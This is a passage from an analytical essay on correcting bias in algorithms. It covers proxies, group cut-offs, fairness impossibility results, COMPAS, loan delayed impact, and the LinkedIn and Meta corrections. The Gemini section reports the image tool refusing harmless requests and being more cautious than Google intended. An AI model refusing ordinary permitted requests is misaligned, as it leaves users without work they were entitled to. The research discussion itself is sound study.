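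Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model can still sort people by sex. If the other features in a person's file, x, predict sex exactly, then sex is some function g(x), and any rule f(x, sex) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)). The rewritten rule makes the same decisions without using sex as an input. More often, the features only partly predict sex, and the model then favours people whose features are typical of women.

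One study simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past employers had hired on experience alone. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11, and the women had longer hair. A published method for equalizing hiring rates nearly succeeded, but it did so by rewarding long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old rule would have hired, because their hair was short. Some long-haired men with less experience benefited.

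Lipton and colleagues admit that real employers are unlikely to record hair length, so they also used the files of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers added discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then applied the same method. A model trained to predict sex from the files did only slightly better than chance, rating a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, 43 applicants in the test half of the data lost their places under the constraint. Five of them were women, whom the correction was supposed to help, but whose files looked more like men's. Many of those who gained places were men whose files looked like women's.

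*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points to a longer-term harm in such cases. The constraint favours applicants from sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants from male-dominated ones such as machine learning. This puts women who enter machine learning at a disadvantage, so the correction may reinforce the segregation that helped create the gap. It also gives designers a bad incentive because, according to Lipton and colleagues, these methods work better when designers add features that predict sex, even if those features don't predict the outcome.

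*Stretching Human Laws* (2022) defends the approach as a "Goldilocks" solution for employers because it reduces bias and, by that article's analysis, complies with US employment law. The approach also guarantees that people with identical files get identical decisions, which separate cut-offs can't do. But as the hair example shows, that guarantee may be worth little to a short-haired woman with 12 years of experience.

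A designer can also use a characteristic in training to stop other features from acting as proxies for it. Yang and Dobbie, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), observe that nearly all the inputs to an algorithm are correlated with race, and propose statistical methods to remove both its direct effect and its effect through proxies. One is to include race while fitting the model, so that a postal code gets no weight merely for revealing it, and then to enter the same value of race for everyone when making predictions. This doesn't aim at equal selection, so if the men in the 2,000-applicant example score higher only because they have more relevant experience, a model without proxies will still select 700 men and 500 women.

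### Separate cut-offs for each group

Separate cut-offs openly use the characteristic when the decision is made. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, compare them to a points bonus, since accepting women at 0.4 and men at 0.6 has the same effect as adding 0.2 to every woman's score and accepting everyone at 0.6. Two people who differ only in sex can therefore get different decisions. If both score 0.4, the woman is accepted and the man is rejected.

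If the aim is equal selection, Lipton and colleagues prefer this method to a hidden constraint. They prove that it makes the fewest errors of any rule with the same selection rates. Starting from the uncorrected decisions, the programme can narrow the gap only by accepting more women or fewer men, and the changes that add the fewest errors are to the women just below the cut-off and the men just above it. Any other rule with the same totals rejects someone while accepting a person of the same sex with a lower chance. The proof assumes that the programme knows everyone's true chances, which are hard to estimate from small or unrepresentative data.

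In the admissions data, the uncorrected model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The constraint raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs raised it only slightly higher, to 78.3%, with the same accuracy, but could reach about 100% by giving up less than one percentage point of accuracy. In a public data set on income, the constraint widened the gap slightly, lowering the ratio between the sexes from 31% to 29%. Separate cut-offs raised it to 53% without losing accuracy.

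Separate cut-offs also keep the ranking within each sex and don't distort the scores. A constraint in training does distort them, so it is no longer clear what a score of 0.6 means. Anyone can also see how large the preference is by comparing the two cut-offs. Legal risk, however, pushes designers towards a correction that is harder to inspect and may hurt some of the people it should help.

Different cut-offs don't always favour one group, though. Women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffend about as often as men with a score of five, so a court that set women's cut-off two points higher would treat people of equal risk equally. In the 2,000-applicant example, by contrast, the scores are accurate for both sexes, so a lower cut-off for women holds men to a higher standard.

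### Why no correction satisfies every measure

Taking the extra 200 women equalizes the selection rates and nearly equalizes the true positive rates, at 83% for men and 84% for women. But it raises the women's false positive rate from 32% to 56%, above the men's 50%. The share of selected women who finish falls from 68% to 60%, compared with 71% for selected men.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are unavoidable in most cases. They considered three conditions on a score:

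- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group with a score of v, a fraction v have the outcome.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as a score meets all three but doesn't help anyone choose between people. A score can nearly meet the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. This is true whatever method people or computers use to produce the scores, even if they know the true chance of the outcome for every kind of file.

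The 2,000 applicants' scores are calibrated but not balanced. Among applicants who would finish, the average score is 0.67 for men and 0.58 for women. Among those who would drop out, it is 0.50 for men and 0.42 for women.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, using the formula

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

where p is the base rate, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV is the share of selected people who have the outcome. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't also have the same TPR and FPR, except in special cases such as a rule that never selects the wrong person.

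This explains much of the dispute about COMPAS. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years, so the first factor in the formula is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for White ones. COMPAS had about the same PPV for both groups, so even if it had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each, its false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual rate was almost twice as high, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White ones. This calculation relies on the recorded base rates, so if arrests exaggerate the difference between the groups, the true conflict is smaller.

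The training programme could equalize both error rates by taking everyone at 0.6 or above, half of the 200 men at 0.4, and 275 of the 300 women at 0.4. Both sexes would then have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 65%. But about 68% of the selected men would finish, compared with 58% of the selected women.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that the competing measures concern different questions. Equal predictive accuracy bears on what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. Hellman therefore gives more weight to the balance between false positives and false negatives. She doesn't think a difference between groups in this balance is unfair in itself, but she sees it as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice.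 Her separation of belief from action seems too sharp, however. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, if a score means different things for two groups, whoever acts on it has a reason to treat them differently.

### Using a characteristic without preferring a group

Critics often describe any correction that takes account of race as discrimination against White people. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, replies that a correction needs a special justification only if it discriminates, and that these critics assume it does without first establishing it. An employer who drops an unnecessary requirement because it excludes Black applicants has thought about race, but the requirement disappears for everyone. Kim argues that some corrections to algorithms, such as filling gaps in the data or redefining the problem, likewise take account of race without discriminating.

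Kim also questions whether the people who do worse under a correction have lost anything they were owed. Building a model involves many choices, and several models can be equally accurate overall while ranking individuals differently. If none of them is the "correct" one, a White applicant who would have got in under another model wasn't necessarily entitled to that result.

This defends a new target well, but separate cut-offs less well. The 200 men who scored 0.4 would have been refused without the correction too, so they have lost nothing. Their complaint is that the programme accepted women with the same score. That complaint compares people under a single model, so it doesn't depend on another model being correct.

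Hellman defends a use of race that goes further than Kim's examples. Suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending among White people but not among Black people. As with family history in the bowel cancer scores, a race-blind model has to give unstable housing the same weight for everyone, but a model that uses race can count it only for White people. Race determines which other facts matter but doesn't itself add or subtract points. Hellman thinks improving accuracy in this way is the most promising route to fairer algorithms, and that US law is less of an obstacle than many designers assume.

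Ho and Xiang give a similar example from hiring. Suppose minority students take fewer optional computer science courses because they feel alienated in them, so the number they take is a poor predictor of how well they would do the job. A race-blind model learns from the majority that these courses matter, and rejects many good minority candidates. If the weight on courses can differ by race, the model predicts better and selects more of them. Removing every effect of race would lose this improvement.

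In both examples, two people who differ only in race can get different scores, so a strict supporter of anticlassification would still object. But the model gives the best available estimate of each person's chances, and an employer can then apply one cut-off to everybody. By contrast, a programme that applies separate cut-offs to accurate scores chooses a woman over a man whose score shows the same chance. That may be justified, but not on grounds of accuracy.

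### Levelling down

A gap between two groups can close because one does better or because the other does worse. According to the *levelling-down objection*, a standard argument against valuing equality for its own sake, making some people worse off without helping anyone is no improvement. For example, raising the eye-disease algorithm's rate of missed cases outside group M to match the rate within it would close the gap but benefit no patient.

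Demographic parity allows this kind of equality. The training programme can equalize selection in at least three ways, listed below the uncorrected rule. A decision counts as right if it accepts someone who would finish or refuses someone who would drop out.

| Rule | Selected (men / women) | Who gains or loses | Selected people who finish | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 0.6 | 700 / 500 | – | 840 of 1,200 | 69% |
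| Add places for women | 700 / 700 | 200 women at 0.4 gain | 920 of 1,400 | 67% |
| Keep 1,200 places | 600 / 600 | 100 women at 0.4 gain, 100 men at 0.6 lose | 820 of 1,200 | 67% |
| Cut places for men | 500 / 500 | 200 men at 0.6 lose | 720 of 1,000 | 67% |

All three corrections are equally accurate, so a designer who asks only for the most accurate model with equal selection rates could just as easily get the version that merely hurts 200 men as the one that helps 200 women.

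Something close to levelling down occurred in one of Lipton and colleagues' data sets, which covers customers who may leave a company. The constraint raised the share of married customers predicted to leave from 15% to 16% and lowered the share of unmarried customers predicted to leave from 30% to 19%. If the company offers discounts to customers it expects to lose, nearly all of the reduction in the gap comes from withholding discounts from unmarried customers.

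Corrections don't always work this way. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, describe a study that one of them had done of American mortgage applications. A fairness constraint reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. Approvals rose for both groups, from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for others. False positives increased by 362%, but the model had learned from lenders' past approvals, so a false positive here is somebody a lender had turned down. Nobody knows how many of these people would have repaid, and a loan could harm those who would not, as well as the lender.

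The objection is also weaker when places are limited. If the programme has exactly 1,200 places, each man who loses one makes room for a woman, so the correction redistributes places and has to be defended as redistribution. Designers can rule out pure levelling down by requiring that nobody who would have got in before the correction loses a place. Lipton and colleagues discuss such a "do no harm" rule only for the disadvantaged group. Extending it to everyone would require the training programme to add 200 places, and 120 of the women who filled them would drop out.

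### What fairness costs in reoffending scores

When a high score brings a penalty, a correction can help defendants in both groups while harming other people. Many researchers have argued that fairness constraints on reoffending scores reduce accuracy and so put the public at risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this harm is overstated, because researchers measure accuracy against arrests, and police arrest Black people more readily. They cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users.

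They first compared people in the COMPAS data who were similar apart from race, and found that being Black raised the risk score by 12% to 19%. In the data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating. In the predictions of an ordinary model trained on those data, the ratio rose to 2.66. The researchers then trained models constrained to satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds, and checked the results against records of who had reoffended within two years. The percentages below follow from the counts they report for 1,244 people.

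| Model | Reoffenders rated high risk (Black / others) | Non-reoffenders rated high risk (Black / others) | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before demographic parity | 59% / 31% | 18% / 6% | 74% |
| With demographic parity | 5% / 4% | 1% / under 1% | 66% |
| Before equalized odds | 76% / 50% | 27% / 10% | 77% |
| With equalized odds | 49% / 28% | 8% / 3% | 76% |

The model with demographic parity achieved equality by rating about 98% of people as low risk. Rating everyone as low risk would have been correct 65% of the time, so this model is barely more useful than having no score. Bias in arrests can't justify a change this large. The number of non-Black reoffenders rated as high risk also fell from 55 to 8, and the argument that police arrest too many Black people doesn't justify that drop.

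The equalized odds constraint supports the study's thesis better. It narrowed the gaps without closing them, and the share of correct ratings fell by less than one percentage point. The constrained model wrongly rated 102 fewer people as high risk but missed 110 more reoffenders. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is at least 2.6 times as harmful as wrongly rating someone high risk. At that ratio, the two changes balance out only if about half of those 110 people were rearrested without having committed a crime that the score should predict.

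Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a constraint doesn't reduce public safety if it removes no more than the bias in the arrest data. They acknowledge that it could also overcorrect, and that knowing how biased arrests are would help. Equalizing the ratings can't provide an estimate of that bias, because the constraint requires the same equality whether the bias is large, small or absent.

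## Setting how large a correction should be and when it should end

A corrective bias should match the bias it offsets in both size and duration. The clinic whose scale reads 3 kilograms heavy will record wrong weights if it subtracts more than 3 kilograms, or if it keeps subtracting after someone repairs the scale.

The kidney transplant credit is unusually easy to size and to end. Each patient's credit equals the waiting time they lost, and the need for credits will eventually end because nobody who falls ill today loses time to the prohibited formula. Most designers have much poorer records from which to calculate a correction.

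### The right number of places and the right people

In the example with 2,000 applicants, a single cut-off at 0.6 selects 700 men and 500 women, and equal selection adds 200 of the 300 women at 0.4. That example assumed accurate scores. If the programme's test instead underrates 150 of those 300 women, whose real chance of success is 0.6, an accurate system would select 650 women, 50 fewer than equal selection does. The programme can defend 150 of the extra places as corrections for a faulty test. The other 50 go to women whose real chance is 0.4, the same as that of the 200 men it refuses, so those places need a different defence, such as a debt owed to women.

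Knowing how many places to add doesn't show which women should get them. If the programme adds 150 places and fills them at random from the 300 women, on average only 75 will go to women the test underrated.

| Places added | Underrated women still refused | Women accepted with a real chance of 0.4 | Women wrongly accepted or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 150 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
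| 200 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 300 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

The last column never changes because the test underrates exactly half of these women, so each place filled at random is as likely to create a mistake as to remove one. A correction of the right size makes the women's total accurate but still leaves 150 individuals misjudged. Better information would reduce that number. If the programme interviewed all 300 women and the interview sorted four in five correctly, it would accept 120 underrated women and 30 others, making 60 mistakes instead of 150.

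The programme also has to find out that the test underrates 150 of the 300 women. It could admit 150 of the 300 at random and see how many finish. About 75 should finish, compared with 60 if the scores were right. But with so few people, a 50% completion rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 42%, which would mean that the test underrates 30 of the 300 women, or as high as 58%, which would mean 270. Four intakes of the same size would narrow the range to between 90 and 210 women. Even then, a 50% completion rate could also mean that all 300 women have a 0.5 chance of finishing, in which case none of them would reach the cut-off.

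### Tying the size to past discrimination

Designers usually have wide discretion over how much to correct but little guidance. Ho and Xiang propose looking to US government contracting, where courts have allowed preferences for minority-owned firms if the government can show what the preference is meant to remedy. The main evidence is a disparity study, which compares the minority-owned share of qualified firms with the share of contracts those firms win. Suppose minority firms make up 20% of the qualified firms in a city but win 12% of its contracts, and differences in the firms' experience explain 3 points of the gap. The remaining 5 points would support a remedy that aims at 17%, not 20%. The city might let minority firms win with slightly higher bids, or reserve some contracts for them.

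Ho and Xiang apply the idea to the University of Michigan, which gave minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point admissions scale until the Supreme Court struck the system down. Under their approach, the size of the bonus would be justified if the university's own practices, such as a preference for the children of alumni, had put minority applicants at a disadvantage of about 20 points. If the university dropped the alumni preference, the bonus would have to end too, because later applicants would no longer lose those points and continuing it would create a new bias.

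Governments have often struggled to collect evidence of how many qualified minority firms exist in their area. A Defense Department programme adjusted bids by race, and a federal appeals court rejected it because the disparity studies behind it were too weak. The court said it was not setting a general rule about such studies.

Causation is harder still to establish, because the approach counts only discrimination traceable to the organisation making the correction. A public agency that trains a hiring algorithm on a technology company's records may inherit the company's bias without being responsible for it. A new organisation has no past discrimination to cite, even if it can measure its algorithm's bias before launch. Ho and Xiang accept that many biases would therefore go unremedied. They add that research has documented the government's part in creating racial disparities, for instance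 through housing policy. They also note that the Supreme Court has suggested that a government may act if it was a "passive participant" in a discriminatory market.

The restriction makes more sense for redistribution than for repairing measurements. If a test underrates 150 women, the programme has a reason to fix the error, whoever wrote the test, and needs no proof of past discrimination. A record of the programme's own conduct would matter for the 50 places beyond that. Ho and Xiang wrote in 2020, before the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, so their argument is a better guide to how large a correction should be than to whether a court would now allow it.

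### When a larger correction hurts the people it favours

A correction can be too large even for its beneficiaries. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model what happens to people after a decision selects them. Their main example is a bank loan, which raises a borrower's credit score if the borrower repays and lowers it if the borrower defaults. If p is the chance of repaying,

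expected change in score = p × gain from repaying + (1 − p) × loss from defaulting,

where the loss is a negative number. In their simulation, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150, so a loan helps on average only if p is above two thirds. The bank has more to lose. If each default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it will lend only to people whose chance is above 80%. A correction can therefore help people between 67% and 80%, at the bank's expense, but below 67% the average borrower loses too.

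Suppose a disadvantaged group has 400 members, with 100 at each of four probabilities of repaying a loan, and the bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Loans made | Chance of repaying among the last 100 borrowers | Average change for those 100 | Average change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | +52.5 | +13.1 |
| 200 | 75% | +18.8 | +17.8 |
| 300 | 60% | −15 | +14.1 |
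| 400 | 40% | −60 | −0.9 |

Without a correction, the bank makes 100 loans. A correction that raises the number to 200 helps the group most. At 300 loans, the group is still better off than with no correction, although the last 100 borrowers have lost on average. At 400, the group is worse off than if the bank had made no loans.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, requiring equal lending rates for Black and White people lowered the average score of Black people. Requiring equal true positive rates left them about as well off as no correction did. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that neither requirement raised lending enough to lower Black people's average score.

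Small groups run the greatest risk of overcorrection. A bank can equalize loan approval rates by lending more to the minority or less to the majority, and the smaller the minority is, the cheaper it becomes to adjust only the minority's rate. Requiring equal true positive rates can instead lead the bank to lend to fewer members of the disadvantaged group than before, if that group already has the higher true positive rate.

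A correction can be larger when it fixes measurement error. If the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, some of the people it gives a 60% chance of repaying really have a 75% chance, and lending to them helps them. The same distinction applies to the women in the training programme. If finishing helps a trainee as much as dropping out harms her, a place helps on average when her chance of finishing is above 0.5. The 150 underrated women would benefit from a place, but the extra 50, whose chance of finishing is 0.4, would probably be worse off.

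The model leaves out some harms of being too cautious. It assumes that a refusal doesn't affect a person, but someone who can't get a bank loan may go to a moneylender or lose a business. The 75 and 150 points are also assumptions, and a person with a 60% chance of repaying might reasonably want to take the risk. These are reasons to measure the effects of a loan rather than ignore them. Instead of equalizing rates, Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank choose the loans that would raise the group's average score the most, while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. In the table, a bank that could give up enough profit would stop at 200. This approach works only if the bank can predict the effects of its loans well. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers a training method that keeps the chance of returning a model with unfair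 long-term effects below a limit the user sets.

### LinkedIn's re-ranking of candidates

Companies have also sized corrections by setting a target and adjusting results until they come close to it. LinkedIn did this in Recruiter, a product that lets employers search LinkedIn's members for possible hires. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a system whose target is the mix of men and women among everyone who meets the recruiter's search criteria. If 32,000 men and 48,000 women meet them, the first 100 results should contain about 40 men and 60 women, and the first ten about 4 men and 6 women.

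The system builds the list from the top. If either sex is about to fall below its share, the next place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that sex. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from a sex that has not yet reached its maximum. The rule moves men up on the same terms as women, and it changes the original ranking less when that ranking already resembles the pool.

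In 2018, LinkedIn ran a three-week trial with hundreds of thousands of users and showed half of them the corrected ranking. Results were representative in 95% of their searches, compared with 33% for the other users. In the uncorrected top 100, the worse-represented sex typically had about 77% of its target share, and the correction raised this to about 99%. The correction did not significantly change how many messages recruiters sent or how many candidates answered positively. LinkedIn then introduced the system for all Recruiter users worldwide.

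This method doesn't need an estimate of past discrimination, but it depends heavily on the target. If women are less likely to list the skills that recruiters search for, some will be missing from the pool, and the system will treat their absence as correct. The target also treats everyone in the pool as equally qualified. If the scores contain accurate information about who suits the job, and men and women in the pool differ in suitability, matching the pool's gender balance can overshoot in the same way as selecting 700 women. The steady number of messages is only weak evidence against a large overshoot, because a message is not a hire and doesn't show how well anyone did the job.

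The trial compared rankings as they were in 2018. The members, the scoring model and recruiters' searches may all have changed since, so the trial's results can't show how large a correction Recruiter would need in 2026.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex when choosing who saw housing advertisements. Meta settled within days, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, and agreed to build a correction it calls the Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's page on the case.

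"Variance" here means a gap between two audiences, not the scatter of an estimate. Meta looks at everyone an advertiser has targeted and works out each group's share of all the advertisements those people saw in the last 30 days. It then compares these shares with each group's share of the views of one particular advertisement:

gap = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of all views − share of this advertisement's views|.

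If women account for 50% of the audience's usual views but 60% of the views of a flat in Chicago, the gap is 10 percentage points. The gap would be the same if they accounted for 40% of the flat's views.

Advertisements compete for each viewer in an automatic auction. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system raises a housing advertisement's bid when showing it to a viewer seems likely to narrow the gap, and can lower the bid for other viewers. To adjust a bid, the system uses a numerical summary of the viewer's activity on Meta's platforms and regular measurements of the gap, for which Meta estimates race from surnames and postal codes. It doesn't use the viewer's own sex or race, so, like the hidden constraint that rewarded long hair, it may miss members of a group who don't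 behave like the rest.

In a two-week trial, the share of housing advertisements with a gap above 10% fell by 76% for sex and 54% for estimated race. With a version that could only raise bids, the share fell by 54% and 30%, respectively. So the more effective version worked partly by making advertisements less likely to reach people in overserved groups.

The settlement with the Justice Department required that, by the end of 2023, the gap by sex be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and the gap by estimated race be at most 10% for 81.0% of them. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked figures that Meta supplied every four months. Meta reports in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that Guidehouse had confirmed its compliance.

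Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system independently in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf and hair care, and labelled one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, the racial gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system's gap was below 5%. They didn't know Meta's target, so they estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements with the system on, which makes those advertisements look closer to the target than they may have been. But the system did give very different advertisements similar audiences.

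Across all 36 pairs, advertisements with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the advertisement reached fewer people in both groups, which is levelling down. Imana and colleagues found that a simpler method, based on splitting an advertisement's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so balance did not require these losses.

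The settlement's target permits such results because it counts views instead of people. If the target were an equal split, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no gap. The target also gives every advertisement the same weight. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the views, so a company could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues present this as a loophole and don't claim that Meta used it.

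The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, four years after the judgment. Reaching that date does not show that housing advertisements would now reach a balanced audience without the system. Once oversight ends, Meta has more freedom to decide how strong the correction should be, and its record with voluntary corrections is mixed. It extended the system to job and credit advertisements without a legal duty to do so, but the effect there was smaller when Imana and colleagues tested it with the hair advertisement. With no correction, 60% to 65% of the audience was Black. The figure was 55% to 60% when they labelled the advertisement as job or credit, and about 43% to 44% when they labelled it as housing.

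### Review dates and stopping rules

A fixed end date, like the one in Meta's settlement, can arrive before the bias has gone or long after. But without a date, a correction can continue simply because nobody reviews it. A designer can instead set a date on which the correction ends unless new evidence supports it. Ho and Xiang note that an employer's voluntary plan to favour a disadvantaged group must be temporary in any case.

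Evidence on whether a correction is still needed has to come from running the system without it. A gap that closes while the correction is running may only show that the correction works, just as a warm room doesn't show that the heating is unnecessary. The LinkedIn and Meta trials both allowed this comparison because they left some searches and advertisements uncorrected. Repeating such trials on a small scale would show whether the bias remains, and outsiders can check by running paired advertisements, as Imana and colleagues did.

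The training programme could compare the women's original scores with the share who finish. If women with an original score of 0.4 finish 50% of the time, the test still underrates them, and the number of extra places should fall to zero as that rate approaches 40%. The programme needs to decide in advance how small a difference it will ignore and how many intakes it will wait for. Otherwise, chance results in a single year could end a correction that women still need or prolong one that they don't. It should also follow the women who got extra places, and reduce the number of extra places early if those who drop out end up worse off than similar women it refused.

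A correction meant to redistribute opportunities can't end this way, because accurate scores don't remove the reason for it. When it ends should depend on a social goal instead. Liu and colleagues describe a model by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen in which employers must hire from each group at equal rates in a market for temporary jobs. In the model, this leads to lasting equality in the market for permanent jobs, where the requirement doesn't apply. A designer who relies on this argument should say how soon the gap in permanent jobs ought to narrow, and consider it a reason to try something else if it doesn't.

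People also disagree about when a past wrong stops justifying a correction. Ho and Xiang think a remedy can reach as far back as the evidence connects past acts to present disparities. But they point out that in the Jefferson County schools case, the Supreme Court treated the link to past segregation as broken once a court had lifted the district's desegregation order. A legal finding can therefore end the case for a correction even if the disparity remains.

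Checks are still needed after a correction ends. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the mix of people applying for loans changes with the economy, so a lender has to maintain fairness continuously. A training programme that stopped adding places after four good intakes might need to start adding them again if it changed its test.

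## Testing language and image models for overcorrection

A correction to a loan algorithm or a ranking of job candidates affects one kind of decision, so designers can compare its results with a single target. A general-purpose model answers many kinds of requests, and a correction that improves one answer may make another worse. To tell whether a correction has gone too far, testers need some requests where it should change the answer and others where it shouldn't.

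### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google gave its chatbot Gemini a tool that generated images, including images of people. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible for Google Search, wrote in the post *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the tool to avoid the faults of earlier image generators. Raghavan gave variety as one aim, because someone who asks for a picture of football players or of a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity.

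But the tool also added variety where it was historically inaccurate. It drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and it appeared to refuse requests for images of white people, according to Gizmodo (2024). Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke". Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the launch.

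Raghavan blamed two faults: the tuning had not allowed for requests that clearly should not show a range of people, and the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. He said the company had never wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

The first fault is an overcorrection in scope, because Google's aim was reasonable for football players but the tool applied it to everything. A weaker correction would not have solved the problem, because it would have produced fewer Black Nazi soldiers but also less varied football players.

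Researchers have since measured both kinds of error. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested two published ways of instructing image models to show diverse people, using requests for scenes from real historical events. On average, the instructions nearly tripled the gap between the diversity of the people pictured and that of the actual participants, and cut factual accuracy by about 11%. The researchers propose giving the model relevant historical information along with the request.

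*Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) tested image models for too little variety as well as too much. Most of them rarely inserted people who didn't fit the request, but they showed too narrow a range of people when the request didn't specify. Adobe Firefly showed more variety but was less sensitive to context. A year after the Gemini episode, undercorrection was the more common fault among the models in that test. The same instruction can also be too weak for one model and too strong for another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) asked models for less stereotyped pictures of people in five occupations. DALL·E 3's pictures changed little, while Grok-2 Image's often changed so much that they became uniform again.

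### The bias dilemma

Language models learn from text that people have written, some of it sexist or racist. Deery and Bailey (2022) argue in *The Bias Dilemma* that if developers leave a model alone, it can repeat and amplify people's prejudices. But removing the bias, they argue, makes the model describe the world less accurately, and people may lose information they could have used to fight prejudice.

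The argument depends on two ways an output can be right. It is *descriptively accurate* if it represents its subject as it is, and *normatively correct* if it is morally acceptable. To show how these conflict, Deery and Bailey imagine a camera, the iBlur, that blurs anything morally objectionable. It would blur a robber's face, so the police could not use the picture.

Their main real example is the word embedding, which represents each word as a point in space so that words people use in similar ways lie close together. In one well-known embedding, "woman" lies near "homemaker" but not near "computer programmer". These distances record how people use the words, not what the words mean. If a developer moves "woman" and "homemaker" apart, the model gets worse at tasks that depend on actual usage, such as judging the tone of a text, and researchers who study sexism in language lose evidence.

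The dilemma arises only if a model is descriptively accurate and gives objectionable outputs because of that accuracy. Some critics say that language models are inaccurate because their training text leaves out marginalised people. Where that is true, adding the missing voices makes the model more accurate, so the dilemma does not arise. Deery and Bailey also doubt that the dilemma applies to image search. When about 5% of the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies were women, Google raised the share of women in its results for "CEO". The change could have hidden a real inequality from users, but the earlier results probably didn't show it accurately either.

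Deery and Bailey usually prefer to leave the model as it is and control its outputs, much as orchestras screen musicians from view at auditions instead of trying to make the judges less prejudiced. The appropriate amount of control depends on the task. A speech recogniser should transcribe a sexist remark word for word, but a chatbot answering a question about marriage should never make the same remark.

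Translation shows how an output control can fail. The Turkish sentence "O bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Google Translate used to choose "he", but since 2018 it has offered both. This control worked on a single ambiguous sentence, but it failed when Deery and Bailey translated a passage about John's brother, a nurse, into Turkish and back. The brother became "she", even though the context made his gender clear.

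Gemini's mistakes seem less like a dilemma if different kinds of request are judged by different standards. A picture of German soldiers in 1943 should be accurate. A picture of "someone walking a dog" doesn't depict a particular person, so varying the people shown doesn't make it less accurate. Requests such as "a chief executive" are harder because users may want the world as it is or as they think it should be. The US government's charge that such corrections falsify a model's outputs is also based on loss of accuracy.

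### Difference awareness

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a test that separates these kinds of request. They call a model *difference aware* if it treats groups differently when it should. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models counted any difference in treatment as a fault. A model that ignored every group difference could get a perfect score on such a benchmark, so the benchmark could not detect overcorrection.

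Their own suite has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half call for treating them equally. Four sets are descriptive, with answers based on facts or law. One question is about a clothes shop that bans headwear for staff. The shop may refuse an applicant's request to wear a baseball cap but not a request to wear a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice. The other four sets are normative, with answers that depend on values. One question is whether a Lakota tribal member or a White American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

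Wang and colleagues calculate two scores:

DiffAware = correct distinctions / all questions that call for a distinction

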